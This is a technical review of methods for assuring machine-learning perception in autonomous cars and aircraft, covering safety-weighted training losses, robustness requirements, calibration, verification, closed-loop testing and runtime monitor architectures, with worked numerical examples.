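Better training can remove only some of a network's errors. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) divides the total error into three parts. Training reduces the error from poorly chosen parameters, and a different network design reduces the error from the network's structure. The rest comes from inputs whose right answer is uncertain, such as a distant figure only a few pixels tall, and developers can reduce it only by collecting better data.

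Ordinary training also treats a missed pedestrian 80 metres away like one directly in front of the car. Developers can change this through the loss function. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, modified the focal loss, which many detectors use:

loss = −α · (1 − p)^(γ − κ) · log(p)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and α is a scaling factor. The exponent γ, usually 2, reduces the weight of examples that the network already classifies well. The new term is κ, which runs from 0 for a harmless situation to 1 for the most critical. It combines the pedestrian's distance with the earliest time at which the car and the pedestrian could collide, and gives the time twice the weight of the distance. Lyssenko and colleagues included distance because a pedestrian right next to a slow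 car had counted as uncritical when they used time alone. The weights depend on a judgement about danger, which can be wrong.

The effect of κ depends on p. For a highly critical pedestrian, the loss becomes ten times as large if the network recognises the pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, but grows by just 11 percent if the probability is 0.1, because the loss was already high. In absolute terms, the loss still grows about 20 times as much at 0.1 as at 0.9, so training still concentrates on the dangerous cases that the network handles badly. In tests of two detectors on nuScenes, a large dataset of city driving, Lyssenko and colleagues found fewer misses of critical pedestrians and no drop in performance for the others.

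A detector can also find an object but put it too far away. Liao, Cheng and colleagues address this in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) with a measure from their earlier paper, *EC-IoU* (2024). The usual score divides the overlap between the predicted and true boxes by their combined area. Their measure gives more weight to the parts of the true object closest to the car.

In a simplified example, a four-metre-long vehicle is straight ahead, with its centre 10 metres away. The usual score is 0.60 whether the predicted box is one metre too close or one metre too far. With the mildest whole-number weighting, the new score is 0.63 for the box that is too close and 0.57 for the one that is too far. Training on the new score therefore favours errors that make the car brake early over those that make it brake late. This difference in scores almost disappears for distant objects.

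Liao and colleagues added the measure to the training of SparseDrive, a network that turns sensor data into a planned path, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent. They also report that detectors trained further with the measure improved on standard accuracy scores.

Neither team reports a drop in ordinary accuracy. This is encouraging, but developers cannot assume the same result, because giving one error more weight gives the others relatively less. A general accuracy score could also hide an increase in false detections close to the car, where they cause ghost braking, so developers who use a weighted loss would have to measure these separately. The weighting gives them reason to expect fewer dangerous misses, but to support a claim about the system they would still need to test the trained detector, for instance with ISCaP's risk-aware metrics.

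### Robustness up to the limit of human sight

Every camera-based detector fails in thick enough fog, so a robustness requirement has to state how much disturbance the detector must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases this limit on human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's answers, it should not affect the model's answers either.

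Hu and colleagues used the CV-HAZOP checklist to select eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur and altered brightness. About 2,000 people looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether each image showed a car. The researchers measured each change on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, for a complete loss of visual information. They then looked for the point at which people's performance became significantly worse.

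This gave two requirements for images altered with frost. When the change is at most 0.84, a model must be as accurate as it is on the original images. When the change is at most 0.91, its answers must match its answers for the original images as often as they do when the change is tiny. Testers can check the second requirement with unlabeled images.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95 percent confidence, but some lost little accuracy. With added noise, for example, the accuracy of the widely used network ResNet-50 fell from 99.5 to 99.1 percent. A model passed only if there was 95 percent confidence that its accuracy had not fallen at all, so a model whose true accuracy stayed exactly the same would fail about 19 times out of 20. Permitting a small loss would make the requirement more practical. Some models did have real weaknesses, and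 one that classified low-resolution images lost eight percentage points when the contrast changed.

A larger study, with 7,718 participants, found a wider gap between people and networks (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*). It tested 14 kinds of image corruption, and no model matched people over the whole range from slight to complete distortion. People coped about equally well with different kinds of noise, but the networks' performance varied, so a network that passes a test with one kind may fail with another. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the newer detectors YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR also lost accuracy steadily as image quality declined.

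Meeting these requirements supports the claim that the tested disturbances will not make a model perform worse in conditions where people can still recognise objects. However, the requirements compare a model with its own performance on clear images, so a poor detector can pass if it is equally poor in frost. The car must also remain safe in fog too thick for people to see through, by slowing down or stopping, and a requirement for the detector does not ensure this.

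### Confidence that a system can act on

MammoBot, the mammography robot, must not adjust its grip while confidence in the posture estimate is low. Such a rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that estimates with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90 percent of the time.

Developers can correct a poorly calibrated network after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities, and they choose that number using data the network was not trained on. Suppose the raw scores are 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 for "no pedestrian", which gives a 0.95 probability of a pedestrian. Dividing both scores by 2 lowers that probability to 0.82. The order of the answers stays the same, so the correction improves the network's calibration but not its accuracy. The National Academies committee notes that such methods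 need little data because they adjust so few numbers. A car could update these numbers while driving, since it can check its predictions of other cars' paths within seconds.

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. To use it, developers choose an acceptable error probability α and measure the model's errors on n new examples, called calibration examples. They sort the errors by size and select number k in the list, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If they extend the range by this error on both sides of each new prediction, then:

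P(true value lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car in front, and its developers have 19 calibration examples and choose α = 0.1. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest calibration error is 1.4 metres and the model now estimates 30 metres, the range is 28.6 to 31.4 metres. The braking controller can use 28.6 metres to be safe. The method works because the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so the probability that it is one of the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 0.9.

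This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case would be equally probable in any order. Independent examples from the same driving conditions are exchangeable. The guarantee no longer applies when the examples are not exchangeable, which is generally true of successive frames from one drive. It also doesn't apply to a new case from a foggy evening if all the calibration examples come from clear days.

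Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all cases. If a tenth of driving is in fog, the range could contain the true distance 95 percent of the time in clear weather and only 45 percent in fog, and still reach 90 percent overall. Calibrated probabilities have the same limitation. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but this requires enough foggy examples.

Strict objectives also require a lot of data. Pai allows a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a missed sign. With α set to that value, developers need at least 4,999 calibration examples, because with fewer the range has no limit. For α = 10⁻⁹, they would need almost a billion.

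A classifier can express its uncertainty as a set of labels. The National Academies committee shows three photographs of a fox squirrel, each paired with a set that has a 99 percent probability of containing the right label. A larger set indicates more uncertainty, and a cautious controller could treat an object as a pedestrian whenever its set includes "pedestrian". The committee found no general method for representing or calibrating uncertainty about more complex outputs, such as the future paths of everyone around a car.

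Both techniques can support a claim that a controller receives trustworthy uncertainty estimates under known conditions. They help little when the detector misses an object completely. If it reports no box for a pedestrian, the controller has no confidence value or range to act on.

### Explanations and proofs as evidence

Tests can show that a model gave the right answer, but not why it did. Developers use interpretability methods to look for the reason. Some methods highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, and others identify the training examples that did. For the model that used snow to tell bears from dogs, a highlighted background would have exposed the problem. Developers could then have added pictures of dogs in snow and bears without it.

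The National Academies committee calls such methods "data debuggers" and says they take a lot of human work. The methods support the claim that developers looked for misleading shortcuts and removed those they found, but cannot show that no others remain, because people inspect only some of the images and might not recognise a suspicious pattern when they see one.

Formal verification can prove that a network's answer stays the same for every permitted change to a particular input. The simplest method calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a network's score is 3a − 2b, where a and b are the brightness of two pixels, and a positive score means "pedestrian". If a is 0.6 and b is 0.3, the score is 1.2. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the score stays between 0.7 and 1.7, so the answer cannot change. If each may change by up to 0.3, the score can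 fall to −0.3, so the proof fails.

In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges soon become much wider than the real ones. Verification programs then divide the problem into smaller cases, whose number can grow exponentially. Bensalem and colleagues report that the methods can handle only networks with few neurons or changes to few inputs. In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee judged from a 2023 competition that the methods were orders of magnitude short of handling networks the size of leading perception models.

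Small limits on how much each pixel can change also poorly represent hazards such as rain and fog, which alter the whole image. The committee considers it promising to train a generative model to reproduce these changes and then verify the network against them. Such a proof would apply to real fog only to the extent that the generated fog resembles it.

A successful proof supports the claim that small disturbances cannot change the network's answer for the images examined. It does not show that the original answer was right or that the network behaves well on other images. Bensalem and colleagues therefore propose statistical guarantees for the component, which engineers would then extend to the system using formal methods. Full proofs are more realistic for small control networks, which may have only a few inputs, and for the ordinary code around a perception network, such as the conservative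 processing step that Cheng and colleagues placed after their pedestrian detector.

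## Predicting system behaviour from component errors

In an offline, or open-loop, test, developers run a model on recorded data, so its outputs have no effect on the next image. In operation, the system runs in a closed loop, in which its outputs change what its sensors detect next. For example, if a network steers a car slightly too far to the left, the next camera image shows the road from a position that may not occur in the recording.

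In a closed loop, the order of the errors matters as well as their size. Suppose a car with axles 2.7 metres apart drives along a straight road, and its steering angle is always wrong by 1°. If the error alternates between left and right from one image to the next, the car barely leaves its path. If the error is always to the left and nothing corrects it, the car is 1.5 metres off course after about 22 metres, even though the average size of the error is the same.

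### Offline scores and driving quality

Most research on this question uses networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, because both the steering error and the resulting path are easy to measure. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 such networks to imitate an expert driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. The researchers measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, then let it steer through a simulated town while the expert's software controlled the speed. The success rate was the share of 25 trips on which the car reached its goal.

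Codevilla and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.39 between networks' mean squared steering error and their success rate in a town and weather not seen in training, after excluding the half of the networks with the worst offline scores. The error therefore accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in success. When they compared three network depths in the training town, the shallowest network had the smallest error but the lowest success rate. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed had made a brief but large mistake in a turn, which hardly changed its average error.

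Adding recordings from two side cameras, facing 30 degrees left and right, to the test data raised the correlation to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly the view from a car that has strayed from its path, so these images test whether the network can recover. Counting only errors above a certain size also helped. Weighting errors by speed, or adding them up over successive images, did not improve on the plain absolute error, although both should reflect how far a car drifts.

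In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison on harder routes with 82 newer models that controlled speed as well as steering. They compared offline scores with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic offences.

| Offline measure | Correlation with success rate, Codevilla and colleagues | Correlation with driving score, Aich and colleagues |
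|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | 0.39 | – |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Share of images with an error above a tenth of the correct steering angle | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Errors weighted by the model's uncertainty | – | 0.69 |

The two measures that had looked best in 2018 did worse in the harder test. Aich and colleagues calculate the measure in the last row by running a model several times on the same input, with random parts of the model switched off. If the outputs differ widely, the model is uncertain about this input, and the measure gives more weight to an error on it. When they estimated the uncertainty from several separately trained models instead, the correlation rose to 0.80.

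These figures may be too favourable. The measure combines several kinds of error using weights the researchers optimised, so it could do worse on new models. They also created some of the 82 models by switching off 10 to 30 percent of a network's units during the test, which added some models that drove very poorly. A correlation is easier to find when quality varies that widely, but a developer usually has to choose between models that are all fairly good. In a small test with a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, ordinary average error predicted the driving score better than the uncertainty-weighted version.

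### Passing offline and failing in the closed loop

A correlation across many models helps developers pick the better ones. A safety engineer also needs to know whether a model that has passed its offline test will drive safely. In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) compared offline and closed-loop tests one scenario at a time. They used two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, and 50 random scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5° on images from a drive along the correct path, and the closed-loop test if it kept the car within about a metre of the lane centre.

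| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Passed offline, failed in the closed loop | 22 | 17 |
| Failed offline, passed in the closed loop | 0 | 0 |
| Failed both tests | 24 | 24 |

The networks Autumn and Chauffeur each passed offline in 26 scenarios. When they steered the car, Autumn failed in 22 of these and Chauffeur in 17. In one scenario the error was below 1° in every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors accumulating over time. They reached the same conclusion in an extended study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

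They also concluded that a large offline error always leads to a safety violation. Autumn's results are weak evidence for this, because the car failed in 46 of the 50 scenarios. A random selection of 24 scenarios would contain only failures about 6 percent of the time. For Chauffeur the same calculation gives about 0.1 percent, so its offline errors were informative about its driving.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the study in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* and objected to two parts of its design. First, an average over a whole drive can hide the errors that cause a crash. For example, an error of 10° for two seconds and 1° for the rest of a one-minute drive averages 1.3°, well within the limit. Second, the correct steering angles came from an autopilot that followed a different path from the network's, so they didn't belong to the images the network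 saw.

Stocco and colleagues therefore looked only at the images just before a failure. They took the correct steering angle for each from the most similar labelled image in the training data. With these changes, the two kinds of test mostly agreed, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. Offline errors accumulated before most failures.

This corrects the earlier explanation, since the errors are visible in single images if one looks in the right place. But the images came from the closed-loop drive, and the researchers knew where to look because the car had already failed. Their result helps engineers find the cause of a failure, though they still need to run the closed-loop test.

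Errors in a component can also have no effect on the system. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, International Conference on Computer Vision, 2023) tested published attacks that alter a stop sign so that a detector overlooks it. These attacks had worked well against detectors on their own, but none made a complete driving system run the stop sign. Their designers had not properly accounted for how the sign grows in the image as the car approaches, or for how the rest of the car responds. An attack that accounted for both did cause violations. A high attack success rate against a detector therefore predicts the car's behaviour as poorly as a low steering error does.

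### Weighting errors by their consequences

Some offline measures try to count the errors that matter. ISCaP's risk-aware metrics do this by counting only errors that belong to a dangerous pattern, which engineers have to define in advance. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a planner-centric metric that leaves this judgement to a planner, the software that decides where the car goes next. They run the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much its plans differ. The planner gives a probability for each possible future position, so the difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions:

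difference = Σ p(plan | true objects) · ln [ p(plan | true objects) / p(plan | detected objects) ]

Suppose the planner can only brake or continue. If the detector finds a pedestrian ahead, the planner brakes with probability 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, and the KL divergence between the two plans is 0.9 · ln 9 + 0.1 · ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a parked car far behind, the plan stays the same, so the divergence is zero.

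The metric doesn't require a list of dangerous situations, but it depends on the planner, so developers have to recalculate the scores whenever they change the planner. If a planner ignores cyclists, failing to detect them will not affect the score. A large difference between two plans is not always dangerous, since they can pass an obstacle on different sides and both be safe.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, score the danger of each missed object directly, from its criticality and severity. Criticality depends mainly on the time to collision, TTC, in seconds:

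criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 · (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives a criticality of 0.01 at four seconds, 0.5 at two and a half seconds and 0.99 at one second. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and a pedestrian very close to the car always has a criticality of 1. The severity formulas are based on accident statistics. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit at 50 km/h, they give an 80 percent probability of serious injury or death, which corresponds to a severity of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1.

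The score for all objects together is:

S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here c is an object's criticality, and w is criticality times severity for a missed object and zero for a detected one. The worst miss comes first, so it has 16 times the normal weight. If the detector misses the pedestrian right in front of the car but finds nine other objects, each with a criticality of 0.1, recall is 0.9 but S is only about 0.40.

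The full metric combines this object safety score with a score for lane detection, because errors in one can make errors in the other more dangerous. An overlooked car in the next lane is more dangerous if the lane detector mistakes that lane for the car's own. Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 simulated scenarios that end in an accident. The average F1 score for objects, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974, but the average combined safety score was 0.552, which they class as "bad". The average safety score for objects alone was 0.697, so lane detection accounts for part of the gap. In one scenario, the object safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as an undetected car approached from the left, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

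The detectors in this experiment were statistical models designed to produce errors, so the results show how the metric reacts to errors, not how safe any real detector is. The experiment also did not test a car driving with these detections, so nobody knows how well the score predicts crashes. The factors of 16 and 4 are design choices, and S is not a probability that an engineer could enter in a fault tree.

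### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids the need for a score. Engineers first work out how large a perception error the controller can tolerate, and then measure how often the perception component stays within that limit. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define such a contract by two conditions:

- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x)
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every y in M(x)

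The true state of the system is x, for example the car's distance from an obstacle, and e stands for surroundings such as rain. The perception component outputs h(x, e), and M(x) is the set of outputs the contract permits in state x. The controller g turns an output y into a command, and f gives the next state. R is a set of safe states. If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, it stays in R.

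Suppose a car drives towards a stopped vehicle at 15 m/s. Its controller starts to brake at 6 m/s² when the reported distance is 25 metres or less, and keeps braking until the car stops. The car needs 18.75 metres to stop and, if its camera takes ten images per second, travels 1.5 metres between images. It therefore avoids a collision if the reported distance is at most 25 − 18.75 − 1.5 = 4.75 metres too long. Reports that are too short make the car brake early but cannot cause this collision. The contract therefore limits errors in one direction only, which a mean distance error would not reveal.

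Engineers can prove the correctness condition if they have a reliable model of the car, but they can only test the conformance condition on data, as with Burton's contracts. The contract then applies to the environmental conditions that the data represent, and someone has to decide beforehand which conditions, such as fog or darkness, affect perception.

Miao and colleagues use the idea to correct perception while the car is driving. The true state is unknown, but the car can calculate which states could have led to the current perception output. It then acts as if the most dangerous of these were true. Suppose a detector can overestimate distances by up to 10 metres in fog, which is more than the controller in the example tolerates. If the detector reports 33 metres, the true distance could be 23, so the corrected controller brakes. The researchers prove that this keeps the car safe if the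 true state is always among the calculated ones and any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

The correction was tested in the CARLA driving simulator on a cruise-control system that also keeps the car in its lane. The system used two neural networks, YOLOv8n to find the vehicle ahead and LaneNet to find the lane. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with the networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 scenarios (73 percent) safe and lengthened the trips by only 2.8 percent on average.

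In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was outside the calculated set, so the proof did not apply. The set came from a second neural network trained on 5,000 pairs of true and perceived states, not from a mathematical derivation. In scenarios outside its training data, the set contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time and missed it otherwise. If misses were equally common in the 45 scenarios and independent of each other, a drive with 100 measurements would have no misses only about once in 10,000 drives. Because 33 drives were safe, the misses must have been concentrated in a few drives, or many must have been harmless.

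The published results for each scenario suggest that the controller also mattered. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one steering controller and three with another. The third, a simple geometric controller, was safe in all 15 of its previously unsafe scenarios, with the same detectors and correction method. The share of measurements that meet a contract therefore does not determine how often the system fails.

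A larger set of possible states would contain the true state more often but make the car more cautious. Conformal prediction could determine the set's size, but a controller that brakes earlier changes which states the car enters, so calibration data collected with the old controller may no longer be representative.

### TaxiNet and probabilistic abstraction

A contract treats an error as either permitted or not. Engineers can also calculate how likely a series of errors is to lead to an accident, by replacing the camera and network with a table of probabilities. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing.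 The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's average error was 1.2 metres for position and 7.9° for heading. These figures look small next to the limits, but they do not show how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. To find out, the researchers divided position into five bands and heading into three. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives the boundaries: "centre" means within 1.6 metres of the line, and "straight" means within about 11.7° of its direction. They then counted how often the network assigned each true band to each possible band. The result is a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives probabilities:

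| True heading | Images | Network reports left | Network reports straight | Network reports right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 |
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.304 | 0.675 | 0.021 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.377 | 0.516 |

A similar table covers position. The tables, together with simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement, form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Software called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

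The first two steps are easy to follow by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead.

1. The controller turns right if the network reports a heading to the left. This happens with a probability of 0.304, and the network reports the position correctly with a probability of 0.842. The product is 0.256. Another 0.010 comes from cases in which the network places the aircraft left of the centre band and the controller turns right to compensate. With a total probability of 0.266, the aircraft is now to the right of the centre band and pointing right.
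2. The controller should now turn left. It turns right again if the network reports "centre" (0.339) and "left" (0.107), which has a probability of 0.036. Rarer combinations raise this to 0.037. A second right turn takes the heading beyond 35°.

The probability of this sequence is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1 percent. By the same method, the probability of leaving the taxiway within three steps is about 0.9 percent.

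The network reported the wrong heading in 30 percent of the images and the wrong position band in 38 percent, but the controller usually corrects the aircraft's course at the next step. Almost all of the risk of turning too far is on the right. The network reported "left" for 10.7 percent of the images in which the aircraft was pointing right, but never made the opposite mistake. A developer can see from the chain, but not from the overall accuracy of 70 percent, that this entry in the table deserves attention.

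The method also addresses one objection to offline tests. A closed loop changes how often the system enters each state, so an average over recorded data may weight the states incorrectly. The chain has a separate row of probabilities for each state, and these rows determine how often each state occurs. The test data therefore do not need the right mix of states, but the images within each state must be representative.

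Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and also assume that the kind of images the system sees in use does not change over time. A matrix estimated from images taken on clear days does not describe the errors on a wet taxiway at dusk. Like Pai's binomial formula, the chain does not account for runs of errors, because it draws the error at each step independently. For an aircraft pointing right, it gives a probability of 0.107², or about 1 percent, for two "left" reports in a row, but a shadow that stays in view could raise this to nearly 11 percent.

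The zero in the table is also uncertain, because after 2,101 images without a mistake, the true error probability could still be as high as about one in 700, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the whole system to allow for limited data, but they left out transitions that had never occurred in the tests. Even with those left out, the calculation was too slow to go beyond a horizon of four within two hours. The model's steps also have no fixed duration, so engineers cannot yet compare its results with a safety objective per flight hour.

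The researchers also added a runtime check that rejects an image if the activity inside the network resembles a pattern linked to large errors. The system then takes another picture, and it stops after too many rejections in a row. About 82 percent of the test images passed. Calculated with the probabilities for those images, the risk of turning too far over two steps falls from about 1 percent to 0.4 percent. The researchers found that the system would very rarely have to stop, but this again assumes that earlier rejections don't affect a new picture's chance of passing.

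### The same failure rate in different driving states

The TaxiNet model follows single steering commands. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to thousands of hours of driving. The modelled car is either at an intersection or on the road between two intersections ("free driving"). It drives either fast (above 15 m/s) or slowly, and it either has to brake for a hazard or does not. These three distinctions give eight states. The researchers used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often a car moves from one state to another.

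In simplified form, the model multiplies exposure (here the number of hazards per hour), misperception rate and crash rate for each state in which the car has to brake, as ISCaP does for each pattern. It then adds the results to get the accident rate. Engineers can therefore change the perception component's failure probability in one state and see how the overall accident rate changes.

In the first set of calculations, the car always reacted correctly to a hazard it detected at once, but might react too late if it overlooked the hazard at first. If it overlooked one hazard in 1,000 in every state, the probability within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving, was 0.001 for a serious accident and 0.0012 for a minor one. Next, the researchers let perception fail in only one braking state at a time. At high speed, the same failure probability led to more accidents in free driving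 than at intersections, while the reverse was true at low speed.

Exposure probably explains much of the difference at high speed. In the recordings, drivers went from fast free driving to braking on the same stretch of road 2,870 times, but from driving fast through an intersection to braking there, still at high speed, only twice. A detector that is equally reliable everywhere will therefore miss far more hazards in fast free driving. Popov and colleagues conclude that developers should first improve perception for fast free driving, then for fast driving at intersections, then for slow driving at intersections, and last for slow free driving; a single recall requirement for all driving would hide these differences.

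They also report that the car's safety depends more on its driving policy, the software that decides how to respond, than on perception. With a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵ in every braking state, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was 0.012, twelve times the figure for perception. However, perception failure is given as a probability per hazard and policy failure as a rate over time, so the comparison doesn't show which component is better.

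The order of priorities is also less certain than the calculations suggest. The researchers could not measure how often a hazard leads to an accident, so they assumed values and varied them. If overlooked cross traffic at an intersection causes a crash more often than an overlooked car ahead does, intersections could rank higher. The exposure figures come from human drivers, and an automated car that slows down earlier would spend its time in different states. The model also counts a situation as a hazard only if the recorded driver braked at 2 m/s² or more, so it leaves out any danger that the driver avoided by steering or did not notice.

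## Architectures that limit the harm a wrong output can do

TaxiNet's frequent errors seldom take the aircraft off the taxiway, because the controller corrects the aircraft's course at the next step. Designers can also add such protection deliberately, using a part that catches wrong outputs or makes them harmless. In their safety case, they then have to show that the model is rarely wrong without another part reacting in time, and that the reaction is safe, rather than that the model is almost never wrong.

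| Pattern | Inputs | Decision rule | Safe response | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, or run-time assurance | State of the system, from trusted sensors | Switch while the backup can still prevent an accident | A simpler, verified controller takes over | The state is wrong, or the switch comes too late |
| Output checker | The model's output, sometimes also its input | Reject outputs outside set limits | Mark the output invalid or use a cautious value | A wrong output looks plausible |
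| Out-of-distribution detector | The model's input or internal activity | Reject inputs unlike the training data | Ignore the output and use another source, or slow down | The model errs on a familiar-looking input |
| Abstaining classifier | The model's own confidence | Answer only above a confidence threshold | Report "don't know" and hand over | The model is confident and wrong |
| Redundant channels | Outputs of several models or sensors | Vote or compare | Use the majority's answer, or none | The channels make the same mistake |

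### The arithmetic of a monitor

Suppose a model is wrong once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system needs an answer. A runtime monitor checks each answer and misses one error in 100. Then:

P(undetected error) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor misses it | model wrong) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

The second factor has to describe the errors this model makes. Developers may have measured it on artificial errors that are easier to catch. If the monitor misses half of the model's real errors, the result is 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is fifty times worse.

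Even a small overlap between the causes of model errors and monitor failures matters. Suppose glare causes a tenth of the model's errors and also blinds the monitor, which still catches 99 percent of the rest. The monitor then misses 10.9 percent of all errors, and the rate of undetected errors is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. To keep that rate below 2 × 10⁻⁵, shared causes could account for only about 1 percent of the model's errors.

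### A simpler controller that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple controller that engineers can verify as a backup. A monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Aviation engineers call the wider family of such designs run-time assurance.

For example, a learned planner drives a vehicle at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, which adds 4 metres. If the planner accelerates at 2 m/s² during those 0.4 seconds, the vehicle reaches 10.8 m/s and needs 15.8 metres in all. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup about 16 metres from the obstacle to allow for the worst command the planner can give.

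With this protection, engineers have to show that the monitor, switch and backup work and that the measured distance is right, but not that the planner drives well. If the distance comes from a learned detector that has missed the obstacle, the monitor will never switch to the backup. Simplex therefore suits learned controllers with reliable measurements much better than learned perception.

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, citing a system that automatically keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. For perception, they consider giving the monitor a separate sensor that recognises conditions the model handles badly, such as low light. This works only if engineers know what those conditions are. They also quote Jha, Rushby and Shankar, who object that the main perception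 system will surely be more capable than the monitor's. Jha and colleagues propose that the monitor build its picture of the surroundings from the same sensor data as the main system, but a dirty lens could then cause errors in both.

If the monitor receives images that the model's pre-processing has already altered, an error in that step can make both the monitor and the model fail. Fenn and colleagues note that engineers would then have to develop the pre-processing as rigorously as the monitor. They also warn that switching to the backup can itself be hazardous, because the backup may behave differently from the model at that moment. Developers often learn where a model performs badly only while training it, so the switching rule may come from a less rigorous process than the monitor requires.

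### Checking or changing the output

A simpler design uses a checker instead of a second controller. The checker examines each output and marks it invalid if it breaks a rule, for example if a tracked car appears to jump 50 metres between two images. Such rules are easy to verify, but if the component reports that the road is clear when someone is standing there, the output breaks none of them, so a checker that receives only the output cannot recognise the error.

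Some designs make the output more cautious instead of rejecting it. Fenn and colleagues describe one in which software enlarges every box that a detector draws, by an amount that provably covers the whole object for every degree of overlap seen in training. An object that the detector misses has no box to enlarge, so missed objects need another remedy.

Another design replaces an uncertain value with the worst plausible one. Suppose a model estimates the friction between tyres and road at 0.7, which gives a stopping distance of about 16 metres from 15 m/s. If the estimate is too uncertain, the car uses 0.2 instead and allows 57 metres. An adaptive version tolerates more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues think the adaptive version is unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because aviation rules require margins for conditions that nobody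 foresaw. They also consider its reasoning circular, since judging how risky the situation is requires the same kind of perception that the design is meant to protect.

### Unfamiliar inputs and "don't know"

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how far a new input lies from the training data, for example by comparing the network's internal activity on that input with its activity on training images. Developers set the threshold beyond which the system ignores the model's output.

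A detector that flags unfamiliar images can produce mostly false alarms even if it is accurate. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of ordinary images. In 10,000 images, it will flag about 10 unfamiliar ones and 100 ordinary ones. At ten images per second, that is a false alarm about every ten seconds. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but then it would react later.

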